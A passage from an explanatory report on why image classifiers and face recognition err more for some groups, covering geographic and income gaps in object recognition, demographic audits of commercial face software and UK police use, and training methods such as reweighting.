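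Domain shift alone would also have affected white concertgoers. It could explain a particular problem with photos of Black people only in combination with the loss of detail in dark skin or a lack of similar faces in the training data. If the training set showed Black people only in daylight but white people in every kind of light, a dark-skinned face in the dark would have been new to the classifier, even though it had been trained on both dark skin and dark scenes. Counting the Black people in the training set would not reveal this gap.

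The remaining explanations involve no shift. A classifier without a "none of these" option, racist training labels, or training that penalised all mistakes equally could have produced the same label even if the training pictures had been a perfect random sample of users' photos. The AI Incident Database's *Images of Black People Labeled as Gorillas* also favours an explanation without shift. It uses a scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, to classify the case as a failure of "specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match its designers' true intentions. The scheme has a separate category, "robustness", for failures caused by changes in a system's environment or inputs. But the database relies on published reports, so its classification adds no new evidence about what was in Google's training set.

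## Object recognition across countries and incomes, from 2017

Since 2017, researchers have used photographs of ordinary objects such as soap, stoves and beds to test whether image classifiers also do worse on objects from places that rarely appear in their training data. These photographs avoid most of the complications of the Google Photos case, such as skin tone, dim light and a label with a racist history.

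The accuracy of object recognition still varies widely with household income. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs from homes around the world that records each household's income. Using it, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that even models trained on 100 billion web images had accuracy gaps of about 30 percentage points between income groups. Few studies of such gaps have directly tested whether scarce data is the cause by changing only the training data.

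### Where the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images came from

Developers who cannot afford to collect their own pictures often train on ImageNet or Open Images, two free collections. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google identified the country of origin of about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. About 32% came from the United States, and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2%, though more than a third of the world's people live in those two countries. ImageNet was similar, with about 45% from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. These shares are approximate, because the pictures the team could locate may differ from the rest.

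The version of ImageNet that most developers use has about 1,200 pictures in each of 1,000 categories. If the category "groom, bridegroom" had the average mix of countries, it would contain about 540 American pictures and 25 Indian ones.

Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures on the web of bridegrooms and other subjects from communities they identified with. The researchers then ran two classifiers on the pictures, one trained on ImageNet and one on Open Images. Both gave the correct label much lower scores on these pictures than on test pictures from their own datasets. The ImageNet classifier often labelled the Indian bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour.

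In every case the team examined, the face influenced the classifier more than any other part of the picture, even though most of the wrong labels were for clothing. This seems to count against the obvious explanation that the classifier was confused by unfamiliar wedding clothes.

They also compared web pictures from 15 countries. The Open Images classifier gave consistently high scores to pictures of bridegrooms from the United States and Australia, while scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. For some other labels, the country made little difference.

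The true gap may be larger, because photos that software could not recognise were less likely to enter the test. The people in Hyderabad used web search, and the team used a classifier to select the pictures from the 15 countries. Labeled Faces in the Wild left out difficult faces for a similar reason. Shankar and colleagues did not retrain either classifier on a different mix of countries, so their results do not establish that the mix caused the gap.

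### Soap in Nepal and Britain

Dollar Street avoids the selection problem because photographers visited homes to take its pictures. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested six recognition systems on about 20,000 of these pictures, from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a network trained on public data. The researchers counted an answer as correct if human annotators judged that any of the system's top five labels matched the object.

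On average, the systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with incomes above $3,500, adjusted for local prices. Accuracy was about 15 points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems had the same pattern.

One picture shows soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it "food", and other labels included cheese, bread, cake and turmeric. For soap in a British home with $1,890 a month, the commercial services returned labels such as "sink", "faucet" and "bathroom accessory". Only IBM's came close, with "soap dispenser". The British labels were better mainly because the systems recognised the bathroom. A classifier that has learned to associate soap with sinks lacks that cue in homes where people keep soap elsewhere.

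DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,221 pictures from India alone to check whether the gap between rich and poor homes simply reflected differences between countries. Accuracy still rose with income, so differences between countries cannot be the whole explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain because each income bracket held only about 200 pictures.

### Unfamiliar objects and English search words

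DeVries and colleagues suggested that the systems had been trained on too few pictures of homes like the Nepalese one, where both the objects and their surroundings look different. Maps of ImageNet, Open Images and a third collection, COCO, showed few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations.

An object may look different because it is of another type, or because it is the same type photographed from an odd angle or partly hidden. To separate these possibilities, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, had annotators compare each of 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures from the same object category and record differences in pose, size, style and other features.

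DeVries and colleagues also blamed how developers searched for pictures. Most collections began with a list of English words that developers typed into sites such as Flickr. When the team searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and then in Hindi, the results looked clearly different. So even if Flickr had plenty of Indian wedding photos, an English search could miss those with Hindi tags. Some household items also have no English name to search for.

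Recent evidence supports the suspicion about language. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the countries mentioned in captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and kitchens, from three large web collections. Among the English captions that revealed a location, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. But in Spanish captions from one of the collections, South America's share was 26.4%. A developer who keeps only English captions discards most of the web's pictures from South America.

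A country's share of the English captions was also closely correlated with the size of its economy (0.82). These figures are less reliable for home interiors, because more than 80% of kitchen and living-room captions did not indicate a location.

One collection had more pictures from Norway than from Mexico, but the Norwegian pictures were less diverse and mostly showed mountains, scenery and bridges. Such pictures would do little to help a classifier recognize household items in Norway, such as soap.

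### When the label does not fit the object

Some of the mistakes on Dollar Street may come from its labels. DeVries and colleagues noticed that "refrigerator" pictures from poorer homes sometimes showed pots and pans that people used to keep things cool. A system that correctly identifies a pot in such a picture is marked wrong. This measurement bias makes the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes look larger than it is.

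In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 38% of pictures in an average Dollar Street category show an object that does not match the label. One picture from Malawi labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal. The estimate is rough because the team relied largely on AI models to name the objects, and those models may be worse at recognising things in poor homes.

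They then changed the wording of the categories without changing the training data. They used CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images paired with text, which can sort pictures into categories named in words. Instead of asking it to find a "bed", they asked for an object that provides a place to sleep, which also describes a straw mat. They measured recall, the share of a category's pictures that the model found. The gap in recall between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 points, and by 11 points with a newer model, SigLIP 2.

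But CLIP's overall recall also fell, so the gap may have narrowed partly because CLIP did worse on rich homes. When prompted for objects that clean dishes, for example, it returned cooking utensils. Prompts that gave both the name and the function improved recall markedly for poorer homes and reduced it only slightly for richer ones. The model was the same throughout, so this part of the gap was due to how the test named the objects. A shortage of training pictures may still explain why CLIP does not connect "bed" with a straw mat.

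### Progress on ImageNet and the gap between regions

By the early 2020s, models had become far more accurate on ImageNet, and researchers had a second worldwide test. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gathered 61,940 photos from contributors in six regions, covering 40 kinds of object chosen as likely to look different around the world, such as stoves. Dollar Street had meanwhile grown to 38,479 pictures from 63 countries.

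In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) ran 98 models on both collections. For each point gained on ImageNet, models gained about half a point on Dollar Street, compared with 1.4 points on three standard tests with unusual pictures, such as sketches. Ill-fitting labels may explain some of the slow progress on Dollar Street, since a better model cannot score well on a picture with the wrong label.

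The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street grew from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the best. Accuracy rose in Africa too, but only about half as fast as in Europe. The weakest models are a poor baseline because a model that recognises almost nothing anywhere cannot have a large gap. ResNets, a family of older but competent networks, had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. Among reasonably good models, the gap therefore did not close, but it did not triple. On GeoDE the gaps were much smaller, about 5 to 6.5 points for the same models, and did not consistently grow or shrink as ImageNet accuracy improved.

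These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training data, because the 98 models also differed in size, design and training method. Richards and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer of one ImageNet model on Dollar Street pictures. This layer turns the features the network has extracted into labels.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% |
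| Dollar Street gap between regions | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| GeoDE gap between regions | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

Both gaps shrank by about two thirds after the training data changed. The new pictures added countries, but they also taught the model what the label "refrigerator" covers in Dollar Street, which probably explains much of the 53-point jump in accuracy. The improvement on GeoDE is better evidence that the variety of countries helped, because the model had not trained on any GeoDE pictures. Still, any set of household photos might have improved the GeoDE results of a model trained on ImageNet. Retraining a copy on the same number of photos from European and American homes would have shown how much the variety of countries mattered.

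### Filtering web data to English

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) reports the cleanest experiment on this question. Developers of vision-language models commonly keep only web images with English captions. The team at Google DeepMind trained the same model design on English-only data and on data from the whole web, with the same amount of computation and three runs for each. They also trained a version on the worldwide data with all captions machine-translated into English, so they could change the images without also requiring the model to learn other languages.

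| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street accuracy | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Dollar Street gap, richest to poorest homes | 32.5 points | 27.4 points |
| GeoDE accuracy | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 70.4% | 68.2% |

When trained on English-only data, the model recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with incomes under $200 a month and 62.4% in homes with incomes above about $2,000. Training on worldwide data narrowed that gap by 5.1 points, about a sixth. Models trained on English captions also tended to mistake landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. One labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

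Only the data differed, so the data must have caused the change. The version trained on the original captions scored just 48.8% on Dollar Street, hardly better than the English-only version, so translation mattered as well as the images. The test's category names are in English, and a model trained on images of an object with mainly Hindi captions may not connect the object with the English word.

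A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have chosen the English-only model, which scored two points higher there. The developer would not have seen the damage, because most ImageNet pictures come from a few Western countries. The team partly resolved the conflict by training on worldwide data first and finishing briefly on English data. The resulting model matched the English-only model on ImageNet and still did better on landmarks. Training in the opposite order did not work as well.

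The remaining 27 points could still come from data, because the worldwide web is very uneven. In the collection that Wang and colleagues used, 35% of the pages were in English, while Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and four other languages together made up 0.8%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a much larger sample of the web would help. They trained models of three sizes on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs without filtering for language or quality. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest, and every model processed 100 billion examples, including repeats. The table shows the percentage-point gap in Dollar Street accuracy between income groups.

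| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

They concluded that more data reduces disparities between groups. On GeoDE the gaps shrank slightly, to between 2.7 and 4.4 points, but on Dollar Street only the small model clearly improved. With 100 times as many different pictures, the training set should also have had about 100 times as many from poor homes, so a shortage of such pictures can't be the whole problem. Between 10 and 100 billion pairs, the medium model got better at identifying which country a Dollar Street photo came from, with accuracy rising from 35.9% to 41.7%, but the gap between how well it named objects in richer and poorer homes stayed about the same.

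Selecting pictures for quality can make the imbalance worse. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to keep the 5 billion image-text pairs whose text best matched the image. A model trained on these pairs did better on tests such as ImageNet than one trained on 5 billion randomly chosen English pairs, but worse on tests of cultural diversity. If CLIP doesn't recognise a straw mat as a bed, it may discard a correctly captioned picture of one, leaving the next model even fewer such pictures to learn from.

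## Testing face analysis group by group, from 2018

From 2018, researchers and government laboratories tested commercial face software on photographs of many people and reported the errors separately for each group. Some of the gaps were far larger than those for household objects. Many face-matching algorithms, for example, wrongly matched photographs of two different people at least ten times as often in one group as in another. The tests measured these gaps well, but researchers could rarely explain them because developers did not disclose their training data.

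### A test set of parliamentarians

When Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, face-tracking software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. A white mask has dark eye holes in a bright surface, the kind of contrast a Viola-Jones detector responds to, so the incident doesn't establish whether the lighting or the training faces caused the failure.

To measure such failures, Buolamwini needed a test set with enough dark-skinned people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked two existing collections. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government test set meant to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience, a test set for guessing age and sex. Only 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, or about 22, were darker-skinned women, too few for a reliable error rate.

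The 2018 paper "Gender Shades" used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and most people in these countries have either very dark or very light skin.

A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because people who identify as Black vary widely in skin tone, and because racial categories differ between countries. The scale is coarse, and three of its six types can apply to people seen as White, which leaves few for the rest of the world. The researchers grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", partly because a label judged from a photograph can easily be off by one type.

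### Errors by sex and skin type

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through three commercial products that label a face as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the error rates.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
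| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them the share of "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. The numbers fit the ordinary meaning better, which is the share of each group's members that the product mislabelled. For Face++, 34.5% of 271 women and 0.7% of 318 men is about 96 mistakes, or 16% of the darker-skinned people, close to the 16.5% that the paper reports for them.)

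The companies' systems were 88% to 94% accurate overall, but darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the test set, accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes.

Averaged across men and women, Face++ had an error rate of 17.6% on darker skin and 3.4% on lighter skin. Face++ made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men, but this doesn't rule out skin tone as a cause of the errors, because a classifier that defaults to "male" in uncertain cases will get nearly all men right and fail on women. Averaging the two sexes removes the effect of such a default.

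Another possible cause was portrait quality, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and vary less in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the 437 South Africans, whose portraits had the most consistent lighting and pose. The error rates for darker-skinned women hardly changed, at 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's classifier made no errors on the other South Africans. Only about 27 of them were lighter-skinned women, so that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11% for this group, still well below the rates for darker-skinned women.

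Differences between the parliaments' photographs therefore cannot be the main cause. Even under consistent lighting, cameras could still record less detail in darker faces, as film did. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might correlate with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training data. For example, if most of the women in the training data had long hair, a classifier might treat short hair as a sign of a man, much as models trained on CelebA treated a male face as evidence against blond hair. Nobody outside the companies could test this.

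### The retest and Amazon's objection

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the three products again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and the overall rate by between 5.7 and 8.3. Microsoft's overall rate had started at 6.3%, so its new version made almost no mistakes on these portraits.

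So most of the original errors came from the software, not from portraits that were impossible to classify. The retest doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better training data. Microsoft said it had both expanded its data and improved its classifier. Companies could also download the portraits and tune their products to them, so the improvement might be smaller for people other than the 1,270 parliamentarians pictured.

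Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. Amazon's product had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. Kairos's rates were 6.60% and 22.50%. About three quarters of each product's mistakes were on darker-skinned women.

Amazon disputed the result. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud-computing business, replied that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, and that their results could not be used to judge the accuracy of facial recognition, which police used to match faces. He also said they had used an outdated version, and that Amazon had found no significant differences between ethnic groups when it tested a newer one on more than 12,000 pictures. Buolamwini answered that if one of a company's products for analysing faces is biased, its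 other face products probably are too, and that all of them need checking.

Amazon was right that the test did not measure face matching. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) make the same complaint about people who cited *Gender Shades* as evidence against face recognition. But the objection does not excuse the errors Raji and Buolamwini found in the function they did test, which Amazon was selling.

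### How matching differs from guessing sex

A program that guesses sex picks from a fixed list of answers using one picture, while a matching program compares two pictures. The matching program's neural network, trained on photos labelled with people's identities, turns each face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The program then computes a similarity score from the two vectors. The people it compares usually did not appear in its training photos.

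Guessing sex requires a network to detect features that women's faces share, whereas matching faces requires it to detect how individual women differ. If a face-matching network's training data contain few West African women, it may not learn the features that distinguish them. Their vectors then lie too close together, and the program gives pairs of different women high similarity scores.

Even a small increase in these scores can cause many more false positives. Suppose that scores for pairs of different people in group A follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the program declares a match above 0.6. That threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, so about 3 in 100,000 pairs pass it. If group B has a mean of 0.3 and the same spread, the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, and about 135 in 100,000 pairs pass. The false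 positive rate is 43 times as high, although the two curves largely overlap. Raising B's threshold to 0.7 would restore the lower rate but produce more false negatives.

*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) directly compares the two kinds of error. If software had guessed the wrong sex for one of two photos of different people, the pair was less likely to produce a false positive. But false negatives were more common for people whose sex the software guessed correctly in some photos and wrongly in others. A bad result in a test like *Gender Shades* is therefore a reason to test matching, but it cannot be used to predict which matching errors a group will have.

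### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

In their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos were police mugshots, portraits from visa and immigration applications, and pictures officials took at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth, limited to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

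False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the good-quality application photos, false positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. They were also two to five times as high for women as for men.

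Many earlier studies could not have found this pattern. They chose a separate threshold for each group, so that every group had the same false positive rate, and then compared false negatives. Real systems normally use one threshold for everybody, because they cannot adjust it to the person in the photo.

The order of the groups for false negatives depended on the kind of photograph. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rate of any racial group. In the border photos, which officials take quickly and in poorer conditions, the rate was generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Police take mugshots with equipment set up to photograph people of all races well, so careful photography seems to remove much of the disadvantage. (Grother and colleagues warn that the mugshot result might also reflect how much time had passed between each person's photos.)

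Gaps in false positives between groups persisted even with good photographs, but a few algorithms had no detectable gap when searching a mugshot database. NIST said in its news release that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. So these gaps aren't an unavoidable result of how similar people in a group look to each other.

### The algorithms developed in China

Most algorithms had high false positive rates on East Asian faces, but some developed in China had low ones, sometimes lower than on Caucasian faces. All the algorithms received the same photos, so the difference must come from the algorithms themselves, as with the similar reversal that Phillips and colleagues found in 2011.

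Training data are the most likely explanation, since Chinese developers can easily obtain many photos of East Asian people. Grother and colleagues also treat the developer's location as a rough indicator of who was in the training data, and think the finding could help reduce the gaps. But they did not see the training sets or retrain any algorithm, and they state that they did not analyse causes.

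Developers in China probably also test their products mainly on Chinese customers. If they choose between versions of an algorithm by counting mistakes on East Asian faces, they will tend to select one that does well on those faces, even if every version had the same training data. Retraining one of these algorithms with most of the East Asian faces removed from its training data would distinguish the effect of the data from the effect of this selection.

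### How much is due to cameras and light

Cook and colleagues tested the main rival explanation in 2019. They had 363 volunteers use eleven commercial systems that photograph faces, and measured how much light each person's skin reflected. They processed all the pictures with one matching algorithm. People with darker skin had slower transactions and lower similarity scores between photos of themselves, as *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* also reports. The effect on the scores varied by system and was almost negligible for the most accurate one.

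Because the matching algorithm was always the same, its training data cannot explain why the effect was larger with some cameras than with others. Bad exposure of dark skin is measurement bias, but training data might still affect how much it matters, since an algorithm trained on many underexposed dark faces could perform better with a camera that underexposes them.

Cook and colleagues measured similarity scores for photos of the same person, so their result concerns false negatives. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that summarises its current tests, attributes gaps in false negatives largely to poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin. It says that gaps in false positives can result from a group's under-representation in the training data.

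*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports that pairs of photos of different people produced more false positives when both faces were too dark or both were too bright. Badly exposed faces contain less detail, so they look more alike. In the photos studied, Black people's faces were on average much darker than White people's, so exposure could account for some of the gap in false positives between the two groups.

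But exposure is a poor explanation for the high false positive rates on East Asian faces. Most East Asian people have fairly light skin, and the algorithms from China did well on the same pictures. Other evidence also suggests that skin tone is only part of the problem. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* cites an earlier experiment whose results suggested that darker skin was not the main reason for lower accuracy on African Americans. It also cites a study in which accuracy was generally worse for darker skin but improved again for the darkest.

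*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) compares several proposed causes, including skin tone, face shape and unbalanced training data. How much of the face was visible in the test pictures was the factor most directly related to the differences in accuracy. Hairstyles often cover more of a woman's face, which could help explain the gap in accuracy between men and women. That gap did not shrink when Klare and colleagues trained only on women.

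### NIST's results since 2019

NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes their error rates by group. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading algorithms had changed in the latest results for one-to-one matching, but differences between groups persisted.

NIST also tests searches, in which an algorithm compares one photo with a database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, gives examples. In one, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, it was about 19 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

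These ratios depend partly on who is in the database, because each additional person is another chance of a false match. NIST's database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur only within a group, and every comparison within a group carries the same small risk, the ratio of 200 for East Asian women falls to about 60 per comparison, because they had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as Eastern European women. The ratio of 19 for West African women rises to about 50, because they had fewer chances, so the two gaps become nearly the same size. This correction is rough, since some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons.

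### The 9.9% false positive rate in the UK police test

News reports about British police often mention a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women. The figure comes from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, for the Home Office (the interior ministry). The laboratory tested version 5.5 of a Cognitec program that police use to search the Police National Database for people in pictures from security cameras, phones and other sources.

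The test used photos of 401 volunteers, 60 of them Black women, and a database of about 180,000 police custody photos, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. To measure false positives, the laboratory searched for volunteers who were not in the database and counted the searches that returned at least one photo above the threshold. The 9.9% figure therefore means that about one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned a photo of somebody else, not that the program misidentified one Black woman in ten.

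The 9.9% applies only at a threshold of 0.80. The table shows how the results change with the threshold. The last column is the share of all searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

| Threshold | False positives, Black women | False positives, White women | Right person found, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
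| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 99.8% |

At the 0.80 threshold, the false positive rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so skin tone alone can hardly explain the result for Black women. The rates were 3.0% for Asian women, 5.3% for Asian men and zero for White men.

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey write that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. That ratio is very uncertain because the laboratory ran only about ten such searches per volunteer, or about 800 for the 82 White women, so their rate of 0.1% represents about one false positive. At a setting of 0.75, there were many more errors to compare, and the ratio was 12. The rate for Black women is uncertain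 by about five percentage points either way, but there is no serious doubt that it was higher than the rate for White women.

The Home Office and the police have not said which threshold police use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the setting police use, the program returned the right person in more than 99% of searches for people in the database. If that figure comes from the same test, the threshold was about 0.80 or lower, because at 0.85 the program found the right person only 97.4% of the time. The false positive rate for Black women would then have been about 10% or more.

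According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

False positive rates in police use may also differ from those in the test, because the real database has about 19 million photos. In the national figures the laboratory cites, Black women made up about 1% of arrests and White women about 13%. If the same shares hold for the photos, the database has about 190,000 photos of Black women (the test had 30,000) and about 2.5 million of White women. If the risk per comparison were the same as in the test, a threshold of 0.80 would give a false positive rate of about 49% for Black women and 8% for White women. The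 gap would be much smaller as a ratio than in the test, but much larger in percentage points. These are rough estimates, especially for White women, because their rate in the test depended on about one error.

Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm by another company, Idemia, for a new national service, and says police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant differences between groups. Idemia was among the developers whose search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives in NIST's 2019 test.

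### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Most of those arrested were Black. British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, Wilding and Boffey write, but nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a wrong match.

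A false match does not lead to an arrest by itself. In many investigations, police set no similarity threshold, and the program always returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50. If the culprit isn't in the database, all of those people are innocent. An officer then has to decide whether any of them is the person in the picture and look for other evidence. Christopher Gatlin's wrongful arrest, for example, began with a search that used a grainy photo.

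Lower error rates for Black people would make some of these mistakes less likely, but would not prevent an officer from treating a resemblance as proof. Nine cases are too few to show how much the software's unequal error rates contributed. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found US police were more likely to run face searches on African Americans than on other people, so even an algorithm with equal error rates would expose African Americans to more false matches.

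## Training methods that protect small groups, and their limits, from 2018

A developer who has few pictures of a group, and cannot easily get more, can still change how the model learns from them. Researchers have developed several methods for this since 2018. One of them raised accuracy on blond men from 48% to 89% on a standard test of hair colour, using the same training pictures. Most of the methods need someone to record which group each picture belongs to, and they usually lower overall accuracy by a few points. The standard tests are also a poor guide to how well the methods would protect a group of people who are scarce in the data.

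### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* splits a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the available information does not settle the answer. Bias, here in a narrow statistical sense, arises when a model's typical answer over many training sets differs from the best predictor's answer, often because the model is too simple. Variance is the error due to the luck of the particular training set. The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences:

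gap = (noise of B − noise of A) + (bias of B − bias of A) + (variance of B − variance of A)

Scarce data increases error mainly by increasing variance. If a model learns about group B from 100 pictures, a different 100 could have led it to a noticeably different rule, whereas with 100,000 the choice of pictures would hardly matter. More examples reduce variance, while a more flexible model reduces bias. Noise falls only if the developer measures something new, such as facial detail that a camera lost in deep shadow. When noise differs between groups, a model without new information can make their expected errors equal only by predicting worse than it could for at least one group.

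The researchers tried this analysis on three datasets and found a different mixture in each. In US census records, a model predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 missed more high-earning women than high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut that gap by 40%. But the model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women, and the researchers estimated that a gap of about 8 points would remain even with unlimited data. For book ratings, their projections suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove the gap entirely.

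A model can be more accurate on a small group than on a large one. One that predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records had its lowest error on Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while White patients made up 71%.

### How error falls with more examples

*Representation Matters* gives a formula for the error on group g that separates the group's own examples from everyone else's:

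error on g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The constants σ and τ measure how much each number matters, and p and q determine how quickly the error falls as n_g and n grow. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose a group's error depends only on its own number of training examples, n_g, and equals 1% + 2/√n_g. For group A, with 90,000 pictures, 2/√90,000 is 0.7%, so the error is 1.7%. For group B, with 1,000 pictures, 2/√1,000 is 6.3%, so the error is 7.3%. To get B's error down to 2%, 2/√n_g must equal 1%, which takes 40,000 pictures in total.

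The first extra pictures of a group reduce its error most. If the developer replaced 9,000 pictures of A with new pictures of B, B's error would fall from 7.3% to 3.0%, while A's would rise by less than 0.04 points. For the same reason, a small group should make up a larger share of the training data than of the users, even if the developer cares only about the overall error. If B makes up 10% of users and both groups follow the curve above, the best share of B in the training data is 0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)), or about 19%.

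The square root in this example is realistic for some data. For small photos of animals and vehicles, the fitted values of p were 0.47 and 0.54, and the total number of pictures had almost no separate effect. But for photos of skin lesions in patients aged 55 or over, p was only 0.20. At that rate, halving the error takes 32 times as many pictures (2^(1/0.20)), compared with four times under the square-root rule. These estimates are uncertain because quite different values can fit the same curve about equally well.

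The formula also assumes that extra examples from other groups never do harm, an assumption that failed for the skin lesions. Of the 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from one study of only benign lesions. When the researchers left that study out, the model's score on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905 (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

### Reweighting and resampling

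Reweighting multiplies the loss on each picture by a number that depends on the picture's group. In a training set with 95% A and 5% B, giving each picture of B 19 times the weight of a picture of A makes the two groups count equally. Resampling has a similar effect. The developer either draws pictures from both groups equally often, which repeats the same few pictures of B, or discards pictures of A until the groups are the same size.

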